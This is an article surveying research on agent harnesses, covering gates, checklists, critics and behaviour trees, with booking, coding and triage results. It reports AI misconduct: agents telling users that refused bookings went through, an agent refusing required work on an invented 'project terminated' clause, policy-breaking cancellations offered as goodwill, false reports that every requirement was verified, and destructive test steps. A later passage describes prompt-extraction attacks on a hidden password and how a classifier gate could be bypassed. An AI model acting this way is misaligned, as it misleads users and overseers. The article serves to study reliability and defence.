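These scores are low partly because a single mistake fails the whole conversation. When given only the transcript, Qwen3-235B handled 91% of the scored turns correctly. Each conversation had 16 scored turns, so if errors were independent, 22% of conversations would have had no mistakes. In fact, 38% had none, so the mistakes were concentrated in some conversations.

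The gate discards forbidden bookings, so its 98% mostly reflects whether the state machine is correct, not the agent's skill. A scripted program that booked every request, with no memory of the conversation, scored 99% behind the same gate. Comparing the directive with the checklist is more informative, because the agent remains free to make the mistake under both. With thinking off, the directive raised success by 29 percentage points for the larger model and 36 for the smaller one. The checklist added much less, and its advantage over the transcript was statistically clear only for the larger model on ten-step plans.

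To find out why the checklist had so little effect, Zhang and colleagues replayed 248 trap turns from Qwen3-235B's transcript-only runs, changing one thing at a time. With nothing changed, the agent repeated the finished step in 21% of replays. Adding the checklist reduced this to 10%, and adding the directive reduced it to 1%. Erasing the agent's earlier booking from the transcript raised it to 79%. In most of the repeats, the agent checked that the step's prerequisites were complete but did not check whether the step itself was. It seems to have relied more on its earlier booking than on the displayed list to determine that the work was finished.

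The smaller model often wrote that the step was done and that it would book nothing, then wrote the booking line anyway. This may be a result of using a line of text to represent an action. When the same model had to call a real tool, it repeated finished steps in 2% of replays, compared with 47% in the text version.

That quirk also affects the comparison between the directive and the gate. An agent may decline a cancelled step but quote its code and work-order number, which the main scoring counts as a booking. The gate discards the line, so its score is unaffected, but under the directive the line counts as an error. A second scoring treats such lines as quotations, and for Qwen3-235B without thinking it changes the four results to 50%, 79%, 90% and 98%. The difference between directive and gate is then no longer statistically significant for this model after correction for multiple comparisons.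 For the smaller model it remains large, at 77% against 97% on fifteen-step plans.

The second scoring also weakens one of the paper's more surprising findings. An agent that kept its own unverified list of finished steps succeeded in 70% of conversations, compared with 55% for an agent given the accurate checklist. Under the second scoring, the rates are 81% and 79%.

### Thinking, and one sentence in the prompt

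With thinking enabled, Qwen3-235B did much better from the transcript alone than it had without thinking, and slightly worse with the gate. On fifteen-step plans with many prerequisites, it scored 95% with the directive and 93% with the gate. The difference between the directive and the gate was not significant on any of the five kinds of plan.

This improvement depended on the wording of the plan. With an earlier version that never said each step should happen only once, Qwen3-235B succeeded in 29% of ten-step conversations, even with thinking. When the plan stated that rule, success rose to 80%. The order of the traps also changed between these runs, but in runs without thinking this accounted for only a few percentage points. The agent had been treating a repeated request for finished work as an instruction to do it again, which is reasonable if the plan doesn't rule it out.

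DeepSeek V4 Pro was the strongest model in the experiment. With thinking, and working from the transcript alone, it succeeded in 16 of 32 conversations without the sentence and all 32 with it. Without thinking, it improved only from 4 to 11. The perfect score is the best evidence in the paper that a capable model may not need a gate for this kind of task, but the sample is small. A model that fails one conversation in twenty would still succeed in 32 in a row about a fifth of the time, and that failure rate would be far too high for payments.

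On ten-step plans, the gate used no more text than the plain transcript, even with a generous allowance for the matcher's calls. In the runs without thinking, the directives led to shorter replies, which also shortened every later prompt. The checklist used about a third more text, because every copy of it stayed in the conversation.

### What limits the gate

A gate that relies on a wrong record will enforce the wrong thing. Zhang and colleagues tested this by randomly changing "done" marks and deleting prerequisites in the gate's state. Success fell from 98% to 72% with an average of about 0.8 errors per conversation, to 41% with about two, and to 6% with six or seven.

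Falsely marking a step as done was the worst error. The agent failed in all twelve conversations where this was the only corruption, but in none of the sixteen with a single deleted prerequisite. When a step was falsely marked as done, the gate usually didn't refuse anything. The harness reported the step as finished, so the agent skipped it. The remedy is to keep the receipts in a log that nothing can edit and recompute the statuses from it. Doing this on the recorded runs corrected at least 97% of the decisions that the errors had changed, although it couldn't restore deleted prerequisites.

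In another test, a different model reworded the user's requests, and the matcher's accuracy fell from 100% to about 98%. This reduced success with the gate from 100% to 78%, and with the directive alone from 92% to 58%. The transcript and checklist results did not change significantly. Nearly all the errors came from one phrase, "the major equipment acquisition", which the matcher matched to a different purchase. The agent interpreted the phrase correctly when it read the conversation without directives, so the added structure had introduced the mistake.

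The gate also doesn't resolve ambiguity between two permitted steps. When a request could refer to either one, the agent should have asked the user which they meant, but it booked one of them in 32 of 111 cases with the gate and in 31 of 111 with only the transcript.

Missing work was the main error left, because a gate that can only refuse cannot make anything happen, as Schneider's theorem implies. Over 1,280 conversations with Qwen3-235B, the agent left out 68 required steps. The state machine had wrongly blocked 35 of them, the agent wrote the wrong code or number in 16 cases, and in 17 it declined although the directive had told it to proceed. In nine of these refusals, the model cited a "project terminated" clause that it had invented. A simple program could have caught the wrongly blocked steps, because every state machine responsible had a visible defect, such as a missing code or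 a cancelled step still listed as a prerequisite.

The paper describes enforcement as needing no obedience from the model, which is true of preventing forbidden actions but not of completing the task. When the researchers moved the directives from the user's message to the system prompt, which holds the agent's standing instructions, the models followed them less closely. Success with the gate fell from 98% to 66% for Qwen3-235B on ten-step plans, and from 97% to 26% for the smaller model on fifteen-step plans. The gate still refused forbidden bookings, but the agent left some of the required work undone. None of these arrangements used the gate without directives, so the 98% in the main results can be attributed only to the two together.

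### Refusals that look like completed work

The agent's reply can also mislead the user when the gate refuses an action. In the basic design, the agent learns of a refusal only on the next turn, after the user has read its reply. With the smaller model, the replies for 70 of 86 refused bookings gave no sign of a refusal and read as if the booking had been made. With Qwen3-235B, this happened for 9 of 27 refused bookings. A refund agent built this way could tell a customer that the money was on its way when the gate had stopped the payment.

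Reporting the refusal to the agent immediately, and having it write its reply afterwards, fixed this. None of the replies that followed a refusal, 89 from the smaller model and 17 from the larger one, read as if the work was complete. The success rates stayed the same.

### From scripted conversations to an airline's rules

The procurement conversations are synthetic and come from one generator. The scripted user always cooperates and never tries to deceive the agent. In a second set of conversations, about releasing software, the results for the directive and the gate were 78% and 93%, similar to those for procurement, but the checklist did no better than the transcript.

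Zhang and colleagues also rebuilt the test in LangGraph with real tools and ran 50 conversations per arrangement. With Qwen3-235B, the arrangements ranked in the same order, with success rates of 34%, 62%, 96% and 98%, although the gate never refused a call. With the smaller model, the directive and the gate both scored 88%. When the user asked for a blocked step, this model sometimes completed the missing prerequisites itself and then took the step. The gate allowed this because each action was permitted by the time the model attempted it. A stricter gate, which also refused any step the user hadn't asked for, raised the success rate to 96%.

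They then used a benchmark built by others, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), in which an agent serves a simulated customer. Its airline domain suits a gate well because, according to the policy document, the booking system does not check the cancellation rules. A forbidden cancellation therefore goes through without an error. The agent's model turned the policy into 16 rules, and code checked every change to a booking against those rules and the airline's database.

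For Qwen3-235B, the gate raised the share of tasks completed correctly from 39% to 54%, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of 4 to 26 percentage points. The agent made 26 changes that broke the rules without the gate and none with it. Showing the agent the relevant facts and rules without enforcing them gave 52% task success, and refusing a forbidden call once but allowing it if repeated gave 49%. The experiment was too small to rank the three on task success. But the agent still broke the rules four times when it was only shown them, and eight times when it could override the refusal. In one case the simulated customer said that a colleague had promised a cancellation, and the agent wrote that it would "proceed with the cancellation as a goodwill gesture".

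The gate made no significant difference for Qwen3.6-35B, which went from 73% to 75.5%. This model attempted an action that broke a rule in only 3.5% of its runs, compared with 24% for the larger model. Most of its wrong changes were errors the rules did not cover, such as choosing the wrong flight or payment method. This fits the formula in the previous section, in which forcing a check helps less when the agent breaks the rule less often.

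Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, had tested four hand-written gates on the same airline domain two months earlier. The success rate of GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, so the benefit isn't confined to weak models, though they did not repeat the GPT-5.2 run. The improvement came mostly from tasks where a gate blocked an action. Gates did not help in retail, where the tools already reject forbidden changes.

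Their results also show that a gate's accuracy depends on its rule. The cancellation gate refused 161 calls, all correctly, but 40 of the 42 calls that the baggage gate refused are in the benchmark's own solutions. Zhang and colleagues had the same problem when they built rules automatically. Their final set blocked none of the 49 changes in the benchmark's solutions, but they had used those solutions to correct it. When the model compiled the policy again from the uncorrected rule format, the new rules blocked 10 of the 49. A business usually has no correct answers to test its rules against, so it would have to write some.

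A gate can also stop violations without improving task success. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested a gate with five Qwen models on the benchmark's airline, retail and telecom tasks. They wrote the gate's rules in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The agents made at least 33 forbidden changes without the gate and none with it. Task success was 72.7% without the gate and 70.9% with a gate that explained its refusals, which was not a significant difference. When the gate refused without an explanation, success was 68.9%.

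### When the gate has to make a judgement

The airline's rules depend on facts in a database, but other checks need judgement. A gate that enforces a poor judgement can do harm, as Zhang and colleagues found on a benchmark of delayed tasks.

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) puts an agent through a simulated week of 80 steps, in which it must remember 81 tasks and do each at the right moment. The signal that a task is due may be an event in the story, a time on the clock or a message in an inbox, and the agent has to check the clock and inbox to see those signals. The score, Set-F1, is 2*TP*/(2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*), where *TP* counts tasks done when due, *FP* counts wrong or mistimed actions and *FN* counts due tasks the agent missed; a perfect score is 1. Finished tasks disappear from the menu, so the agent can't repeat them, and the main difficulty is recognising when a task is due.

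For this benchmark, the harness kept a record of each task and its trigger. The matcher decided which tasks were due, and one version of the gate refused any action that the matcher had not approved. Another version refused only tasks that the record listed as finished or cancelled. The scores are averages of four runs through the same week:

| Arrangement | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|
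| Transcript only | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Record shown to the agent | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Directive | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Gate on the matcher's judgement | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Gate on finished and cancelled tasks only | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Simply showing the record worked best for the larger model and tied with the directive for the smaller one. With the smaller model, the matcher recognised only 37% of the tasks that were due, so the gate blocked about 21 actions per run, about 17 of them correct, and the agent did worse than with no help. The larger model's matcher was better, but the agent also followed the matcher's wrong announcements. Under the directive, the agent took about 21 wrong actions per run, 17 or 18 of which the matcher had announced.

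Liu and Gabriel had found a similar effect with reminders to check the clock and inbox. The average score across eight models was 0.60 without reminders, 0.65 when the agent could choose whether to switch them on, and 0.57 when the harness imposed them every hour.

A harness can use its record to suggest actions as well as to refuse them. In *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system that records pending tasks and proposes the ones that seem due, alongside the agent's own choices. A review step can drop proposals that the record doesn't support. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system raised the PM-Bench score from 0.52 to 0.76. The share of tasks the agent missed fell from 57% to 25%, and false alarms fell by more than half.

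## Experiments on making coding agents check their work

An airline can write its cancellation rules as code, but no such rule can establish whether a new program does what its user wanted. Someone has to run the program and judge the result. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, compared 17 ways of getting coding agents to do this, or of getting another model to do it for them. (They are a different team from the one that ran the procurement test.)

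Without intervention, the agents rarely checked their work right after changing it. Depending on the model, they followed only 6.2% to 13.6% of their editing turns with a recognised checking command before editing again or finishing. Making several edits before a test is normal practice, and the count probably misses some unusual checks, but a harness would still have many opportunities to intervene.

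### Four layers of checking

The 17 designs fall into four layers, which intervene at different points in the work:

- **Initial instructions** tell the agent to run its work the way a user would, read the real output and fix what is wrong. They go either in the system prompt or in the user's request.
- **Reminders** repeat this advice during the work, after each edit or every third turn, up to four times.
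- **Completion gates** respond when the agent tries to finish. The harness sends one more message, which asks the agent to reread its changes, asks it to run them, or announces that the task is not complete.
- **Independent review** brings in a second model, the critic, before the harness accepts the work.

Every agent that reaches the gate receives the same message that its task is not complete, whether its work is right or wrong. The message cites "an automated verification pass", but no such pass has taken place. Some versions of the gate open early, once 80% of the time limit has passed. All versions let the agent finish the next time it stops, whatever it has done since the message.

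The critic starts with an empty conversation and receives the task and the agent's changes. In two of the four designs, it also receives a full record of what the agent did. It can run commands in the agent's workspace but may not alter the deliverable. It is prompted to list the task's requirements, test each one by running something, and report what it observed. If it objects, the agent receives the findings and revises the work. The harness then accepts the revision without another review.

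### Tasks, noise and prices

Seven models each attempted tasks from two automatically graded benchmarks, three times per task. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line jobs, such as configuring a web server. SWE-bench Verified consists of real bugs to fix in open-source Python projects. The researchers picked 31 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, which a pilot had shown to be a mix of easy, uncertain and hard. For SWE-bench Verified, they started with 30 tasks spread evenly over three levels of human repair time, then adjusted the set after seeing how the plain agents did. They wanted tasks on which scores could rise or fall, so the gains on the full benchmarks may be smaller.

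The samples are also small. For most models, one more success on Terminal-Bench raises the score by about 1.2 percentage points. If every run were independent, the standard error of a gain would be about 8 points for one model and 3 points for the average of seven. Comparing results on the same tasks reduces this noise somewhat, but an average gain of 3 points could still be due to chance.

Cost means the list price of everything the models read and wrote, including the critic's work and any revisions, relative to the plain agent's cost. The critic was always Qwen3.7-Plus, which costs $1.19 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The most expensive coding models cost $5.37 per million, and DeepSeek V4-Flash costs $0.30, less than the critic.

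The plain agents solved 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench tasks. The gains below are in percentage points, averaged over the models.

| Design | Gain, Terminal-Bench | Gain, SWE-bench | Cost, Terminal-Bench | Cost, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the system prompt | +3.3 | +3.9 | 1.08× | 0.94× |
| Instructions in the user's request | +1.2 | −1.1 | 1.03× | 0.93× |
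| Reminders (3 designs) | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.90–1.12× | 0.85–0.89× |
| Gates that ask for a check (5 designs) | +0.7 to +4.8 | −0.5 to +4.1 | 1.13× (early recheck) | 1.20× (early recheck) |
| Gates that reject the work (3 designs) | +2.1 to +6.0 | +4.1 to +6.2 | 1.60–1.76× | 1.48–1.56× |
| Separate critic (4 designs) | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.13–1.25× | 1.00–1.04× |

The critic did best on Terminal-Bench, where its larger gains are unlikely to be due to chance. On SWE-bench, its main advantage is its lower price. Its average gain there comes largely from one model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, which gained between 14 and 21 points. Without Kimi, the four critic designs average gains of 1.9 to 4.8 points, compared with 6.7 for the early rejection gate. Someone using another model and concerned only with accuracy would have no clear reason to prefer the critic on similar tasks.

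### When a second look does damage

The averages don't show how much results differed between models. DeepSeek V4-Pro gained 17.9 points on Terminal-Bench with the early rejection gate, while the cheaper V4-Flash lost 10.7 points with a gate that prompted it to run and check its work. Six of the eight gates lowered Kimi's score on that benchmark. Accuracy fell in 27 of the 112 combinations of gate, model and benchmark, and in 5 of 56 with the critic.

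One case study shows how a gate can do harm. The agent had to set up a server that publishes each branch of a Git repository as a web page. Kimi had finished the job when the gate required it to run the work the way a user would. It wrote test text into the published branches, left it there and failed the task. In the run without a gate, Kimi also tested the server but restored the required text afterwards. Qwen3.7-Max failed the same task under the initial instructions, after it deleted the repository to prepare for another test and lost the script that published the pages.

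Gates also led to real repairs. MiniMax-M2.5 had to write a pattern that finds dates in log lines containing an internet address, and it assumed the date would come after the address. When it was told the task was incomplete, it tried more examples, found the lines its pattern had missed, and passed.

The rejection message produces this kind of luck by making agents do extra work. After a rejection phrased as coming from the user, the typical agent took another 12 to 19 steps, depending on the model, compared with 4 to 6 after a request to reread the changes. Agents changed files in 86% to 96% of runs after the rejection. Since every agent gets the message, whether or not its solution is correct, many of those edits must have been to solutions that were already correct.

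Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, found the same trade-off more clearly. They collected 212 software changes that had introduced a defect that developers repaired only later. Agents attempted the original change, and in one condition they then reviewed and repaired their own patch. Self-review helped them avoid the later defect, but they completed the original task less often. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of patches that completed the original task fell from 84.4% to 69.8%, while the share that both completed it and avoided the later defect rose from 18.4% to 24.1%. With Claude Opus 5, the first share fell from 77.8% to 68.4% and the second rose from 24.5% to 35.9%.

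### Forcing a check and changing the checker

An agent can check its work and still run the wrong check. In the study by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, V4-Flash had to speed up a database query. After several reminders, it confirmed that the new query gave identical output and ran about 320 times faster, then stopped. The query failed because the grader required a run time within 5% of a reference solution, and it took about a third longer than the reference.

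Other work suggests that this is common. *DeployBench* (2026) tests whether agents can install and run the software behind research papers. For three of the five models, every failure in which the agent chose to stop came after a meaningful check, but the check tested the wrong thing or was too weak. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) reports that 28% of patches failed even when the agent had run the test file containing the grader's hidden tests and its own run had passed. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) manually reviewed 45 failed command-line tasks and found that in all 45, the agent's closing report had declared every requirement verified.

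In the refund arithmetic, a completion gate mainly makes the agent skip fewer checks, because a model that misread the task still chooses the test and interprets the result. A separate critic can also reduce false acceptance, which is why Herd used a fresh reviewer. However, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a separate reviewer may still share the training biases of the agent that wrote the code.

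The critic's best findings were specific. For example, Qwen3.7-Max had to translate a COBOL accounting program into Python, and its translation passed the agent's own tests on valid and invalid transactions. The critic tried a payment larger than the buyer's balance. The Python program wrote a minus sign that COBOL's unsigned field leaves out, so the record was one character too long. After receiving this example, the agent reproduced the fault, fixed it and passed.

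The experiment cannot show which feature of the critic made the difference. Unlike the gates, the critic was a different model from the agent, had a fresh conversation, and described actual faults. A useful extra condition would have used the coding model itself as the critic, in a fresh conversation.

### More critics, more rounds

Additional review helped somewhat. With one version of the critic on Terminal-Bench, a single round gave 62.7% accuracy at $0.47 per attempt, and allowing up to four rounds gave 66.1% at $0.77. Having four critics review the same delivery separately, followed by one revision, gave 65.8% at $0.62. The critics cost about $0.14 either way, but repeated rounds cost more overall because the expensive coding agent has to resume work each time. The effect of repeated rounds also varied by model. A second round raised Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi from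 60.7% to 58.3%.

In the panel of four, any one critic could send the work back, so each extra critic was another chance to catch a fault. The retries in the refund example had the opposite effect, because each retry gave a bad draft another chance to pass.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also built VisualBench, a set of 18 tasks such as making a playable game, a spreadsheet or a 3D scene. Raters from a company's internal data team compared each result with the plain agent's, without knowing which was which. A design's net preference is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. This was −3.2 points for both instructions and reminders, +2.7 for an early recheck, and between +13.2 and +23.8 for the critic. The critic did best when it saw only the task and the changes and had to look at the rendered result.

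Much of that success again comes from one model, Qwen3.8-Max, which scored between +71 and +92 with the critic. The other six models averaged about +4 to +13, which still favours the critic, but by much less. Giving the critic the agent's full record lowered its scores on VisualBench and raised its own cost on the coding benchmarks by 29% to 43%, so the researchers recommend leaving the record out by default.

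### Why weak reviewers can still help

Two studies found much less value in a separate reviewer. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 105 programming problems. The model solved 77% alone, and the same share after criticising its own code or with one separate reviewer. With two reviewers it solved 75%. Only more elaborate schemes helped. The best added a second agent to criticise the review before the coding agent acted on it, and solved 87%. The difference may be because these reviewers just read the code and gave an opinion, whereas the critic in the larger study had to run things.

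The scheme with a criticised review solved 75.2% of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, against 71.6% for the plain agent, but used about four and a half times as many tokens. The scheme could also cause failures. In one task, the reviewer raised the possibility of a user calling a certain function separately. The task didn't require handling that case, but the coding agent changed the code to allow for it and failed, whereas the plain agent passed.

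*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) reports the most discouraging results. Ten models were asked to accept or reject wrong and correct implementations of the same requests. They could write and run their own tests, but were right 53% of the time. Seven accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong code. The other three, all GPT models, were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. The GPT models were more lenient towards their own work, accepting 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations and 37% to 52% of other models'. They also rejected far more of the other models' correct code, which weakens the case for using a different model as reviewer.

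A reviewer that judges code poorly can still help an agent, which may explain how a critic adds 6 to 9 points despite these findings. Claude Opus 5.5, the best reviewer in the group, rejected 23% of wrong code and 8% of correct code. If it reviewed an agent's work on 100 tasks, 55 of them solved, it would reject about 10 of the 45 failures and 4 of the 55 successes. An agent that repaired a third of those 10 failures would solve 3 or 4 more tasks. False alarms do little harm, because the agent can look again and leave the work alone. When Cuadron and Gupta deliberately rejected correct work from two models, about 98% of the needless repair rounds left it correct.

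They also measured what a perfect judge would add. Agents worked through chains of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the last, and completed 51% of the chains on average. When the harness correctly reported that a request had failed and gave them one chance to repair it, they completed 59%. The repairs had a downside here too, as the share of chains in which something that had been working later broke rose by 3 to 9 points. Repeating the failure report without details quickly became less useful. Naming the failing tests once helped as much as about three rounds of those reports, which supports the idea that the critic's specific examples matter.

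### Advice and vetoes

The checker cannot stop the work from being submitted in any of the 17 designs. The harness forces the check, but the agent decides how to respond. It may repair the fault, misunderstand it, dispute it or run out of time. On a task about cancelling programs cleanly, the critic correctly confirmed the fault, but GLM-5.2 reached the 45-minute limit before repairing it.

*VReAct* (2026), a proposed agent design, uses "verification" only for a verdict that comes from outside the component that did the work and that the controlling program enforces. The critic's verdict comes from outside but isn't enforced. There is little reason to enforce it on a benchmark, because a solution the harness withholds scores the same as a wrong one. In a company, a refused change can go to a person, so refusing it is useful even if the agent can't repair it, but these accuracy gains don't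 measure that benefit.

A judge also needs to be much more accurate to hold a veto than to give advice. Opus 5.5 might turn 3 or 4 failures in 100 into successes as an adviser, but it would let through 77% of the wrong code if it were the only barrier. Where a project has reliable tests, running them in code is a better veto, and the critic can look for what they miss.

Developers can build either arrangement with hooks, which *YUL* (2026) describes as commands that the harness, rather than the model, runs at fixed points in the agent's loop. A hook before a tool call can block the call and return a message. *Mixture of Self-Improving Branches For Agent Harness Optimization* (2026) includes a gate that blocks the agent once to request verification and never blocks it again, even if the agent later changes more files. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) describes a guard that uses more information.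 It replaces the agent's signal that it has finished with a warning when, for example, a required file is missing or a failure remains unresolved.

According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a failed hook lets the action go ahead for most events unless the developer has set it to block on failure, and that setting has no effect for some events. A hook that runs after an action cannot undo the action's external effects. A developer who wants a hook to be able to block a deployment or a payment has to run it before the call, and crash the hook on purpose to test whether the call still goes through.

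## Tests of complete behaviour-tree and state-machine agents

The experiments on task state and on self-checking mostly changed one part of a harness at a time. People who build a complete agent around a tree or a state machine usually compare it with a simpler agent, which nearly always scores lower. Besides any checks, the complete agent may have shorter prompts, fewer options at each step and a procedure worked out in advance, and each of these could raise the score by itself. Five systems published between 2024 and 2026 come with enough detail to separate some of these effects.

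### A database agent with a verify state

*StateFlow* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turned an agent that answers questions from a database into a state machine with six states. In Init, code lists the tables. In Observe, the model looks up the columns it needs, and in Solve it writes a query. In Verify, it judges whether the output answers the question and, if so, submits the answer. The Error state handles failed commands, and End stops the run.

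Code chooses the next state based on the last command and its result. A failed command leads to Error, a successful request to describe a table leads to Solve, and a successful query leads to Verify. Each state has its own short instruction, so the model doesn't have to work out which stage it has reached.

The comparison agent used ReAct, a prompting method in which the model writes a thought before each action. It had one long prompt with four worked examples. Wu and colleagues also tested a refined ReAct prompt, whose examples follow the same procedure as the state machine, and versions of StateFlow with one state removed. All the agents in this table used GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,034 questions:

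| Agent | Success | Model cost |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 50.7% | $17.70 |
| ReAct with the refined prompt | 57.7% | $18.10 |
| StateFlow without Observe | 57.8% | $4.64 |
| StateFlow without Error | 58.8% | $4.05 |
| StateFlow without Verify | 62.3% | $3.68 |
| StateFlow | 63.7% | $3.82 |

The paper's abstract describes the gain over ReAct as 13%, meaning 13 percentage points. The refined prompt alone added 7 points, so about half of the gain came from the procedure. With GPT-4, however, the refined prompt scored 57.9%, slightly below the original prompt's 60.2%. StateFlow reached 69.3%, so the state machine contributed something that the refined prompt did not.

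Removing the Verify state, the only one that resembles a checkpoint, lowered the score by 1.5 points, or about 15 questions, which could be chance. Verify makes the model look at its result again, but the model both judges the answer and submits it, so nothing in the state machine stops a wrong one. Removing Observe, which helps the model find the right tables, or Error, which helps it recover from mistakes, lowered the score by 5 or 6 points.

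StateFlow costs less than ReAct mainly because its prompts are shorter. The ReAct agent sends its full 2,043-token prompt with every call, whereas the longest instruction in StateFlow has 400 tokens.

On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, success rose from 55.5% to 83.3%. The cost fell from $6.60 to $2.60, about two fifths of the original rather than the third given in the abstract. This state machine has a check that works more like a postcondition. When the agent picks up an object, the machine compares it with the target and, if they don't match, moves to a state in which the agent puts the object down. The target comes from a model call at the start of the task, and the machine treats it as correct. Wu and colleagues didn't test the agent without this check, so its share of the 28-point gain in success is unknown.

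Extra attempts did not make up for ReAct's lack of structure. The agents used Reflexion, writing notes on their failures and trying again over six rounds. StateFlow improved from 84% to 95%, while ReAct improved from 55% to 75%, still below StateFlow's first attempt.

### Walking a clinical decision tree one node at a time

StateFlow's machines have only a handful of states, but a medical triage procedure can have hundreds. In *Arbor*, Silva, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) tested whether code should track the agent's position in such a procedure. They work for Sword Health, a digital health company, and its triage tree for this test has 449 nodes and 980 connections.

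Arbor stores the current node in a database. After each message from the patient, code retrieves only the connections out of that node, about two on average. A model picks one, or answers "stay" if the message doesn't settle the question. If the model picks a connection, code retrieves the connections out of the new node and the model chooses again, so a single message can move the conversation through several nodes. When the model answers "stay", a second model call writes the reply to the patient.

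The comparison agent had the whole tree in its prompt, about 120,000 tokens, and did everything in one call. Silva and colleagues took 20 written conversations between clinicians and patients and marked the correct next node for each of the 174 turns. They ran ten model configurations five times each. The table gives the share of turns that ended at the correct node, for six of the ten and for the average:

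| Model | Whole tree in the prompt | Arbor |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84% | 91% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 83% | 91% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning effort | 63% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 38% | 88% |
| Qwen3 30B | 15% | 67% |
| Average of all ten | 59% | 88% |

The average gain of 29 points comes mostly from models that handled the long prompt badly. The three models with the strongest baselines gained between 7 and 10 points. Models have improved since, so a repeat with current ones would probably find a smaller difference in accuracy. The difference in cost should last longer, because the single-prompt agent processes the entire tree on every turn. The single-prompt agent cost an average of 16.6 cents per turn, compared with 1.2 cents for Arbor. Arbor was also faster on average, although with Claude Sonnet 4.5 it took about twice as long.

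Silva and colleagues describe the two agents as having equivalent information, but Arbor's prompt includes the current node, while the single-prompt agent has to infer its position in the tree from the conversation. Some of the gain must come from this difference alone, and testing a third agent with the whole tree in its prompt and its position marked would have shown how much.

Nine of the ten configurations scored between 88% and 92% with Arbor, which suggests a common ceiling. The scoring may be a cause, because it counts a request for clarification as an error whenever the reference path continues to the next step, and some of those requests may have been reasonable.

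*Arbor*'s figures also describe single turns. The conversations had about nine turns each, and if errors were independent, an agent that is right on 91% of turns would complete about 44% of conversations without a mistake. Arbor only moves forward unless the tree's designers have added a connection back to an earlier node, so the agent can't easily go back after a mistake or when a patient corrects an earlier answer.

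The structure prevents the model from jumping to an unrelated part of the tree, but the model can still choose the wrong connection. It can also skip a node's question if it infers that the patient has already answered, so the tree doesn't guarantee that the agent asks every question on the path. A clinic that wants a certain warning sign checked every time would have to write that node so that only an explicit answer lets the conversation continue.

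*Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) reports 99.1% accuracy for a similar system in which GPT-4o mini, a small model, chose the next step. In that test, language models wrote the patients' replies, and the system got credit for asking a patient to confirm an unclear answer. Arbor's figures are much lower, but they come from real conversations and are a better guide to what a clinic could expect.

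Dividing the work between two calls did not make the replies noticeably worse. Three physical therapists rated replies from both agents on 50 turns where both had chosen the correct node. They accepted 97.3% of Arbor's replies and all of the single-prompt agent's. Among the accepted replies, Arbor's scored 3.67 out of 4 and the single-prompt agent's scored 3.62.

### A screening question before the answer

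In 2024, Kelley tested a node whose only purpose is to stop something harmful, which neither StateFlow nor Arbor has. The test used Dendron's model-based condition node to protect a password. The agent's system prompt contained the password and an instruction not to reveal it. Kelley wrote six messages meant to extract the password, and GPT-4 produced 20 variations of each, for a total of 120 attacks.

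Six open models, with 7 or 13 billion parameters, faced these attacks. Alone, they kept the password secret in 23% to 80% of cases. In the behaviour tree, a condition node first asked the same model whether the user was requesting the prompt or the password. If the model answered yes, the tree sent the message to a separate handler for unsafe requests. Otherwise, the model replied as before. With this check, the models kept the password secret in 96% to 100% of cases. The models hadn't changed, so the improvement came from asking them to classify the message before replying.

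Kelley then used MixTAO as the classifier for all six models, because it had been the best at telling attacks from harmless messages. Most of the results barely changed, but OpenHermes kept the secret in only 55.8% of cases, down from 97.5% when it did its own classification.

Kelley leaves explaining this drop to future work. A weak classifier doesn't explain it well. OpenHermes leaked the password in 53 of the 120 attacks, so at least 53 should have got past the classifier. Without the tree, MixTAO had withstood only 29 of the 120, so if 53 had reached it behind the same classifier, it should have leaked the password in at least 24. It leaked the password in only two. Unless the classifier's outputs changed between runs, something else must have differed, such as a mistake in the program or a leak from the handler for unsafe requests. Whatever the cause, a tree with the intended structure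 leaked the password in nearly half of the attacks.

Kelley nevertheless concludes there is strong evidence that behaviour trees can provide "safety guarantees" that an untuned model can't. The tree guarantees only that the classifier runs before the model replies. Despite the perfect scores, the test leaves open one of the four conditions for a sound gate, that the verdict is correct. A system that stops all 120 attacks could still fail on up to 2.5% of similar ones, at the 95% confidence level. The test also covered a narrow range of attacks, all derived from six messages and none written to get around the classifier's question.

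The test of the full tree also didn't measure how many harmless messages the tree refused. This matters for Mistral 7B, which was hardly better than chance at telling attacks from harmless messages, yet never revealed the secret when it screened its own messages. Kelley finds this combination odd. A classifier that flags nearly everything would produce it, but would also make the agent useless by blocking most harmless messages.

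Code could have protected this particular secret more simply. Kelley's program scored each reply by looking for the exact password, and a gate could make the same check before sending the reply, so it would score 100% on this test. An attacker could defeat that gate by asking for the password backwards, and a model's judgement would be useful against such requests.

### Offering only the valid choices

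Wake and Wagle (2026), in *SharedKV-BT*, use a behaviour tree to limit what the model can choose in the first place. Each node has a short list of valid options, such as the ways to grasp an object and the objects within reach. As in Dendron's condition node, the program scores each option by how probable the model finds it and takes the highest. For an option *c* made up of the tokens *t*₁ to *tₘ*, the score is

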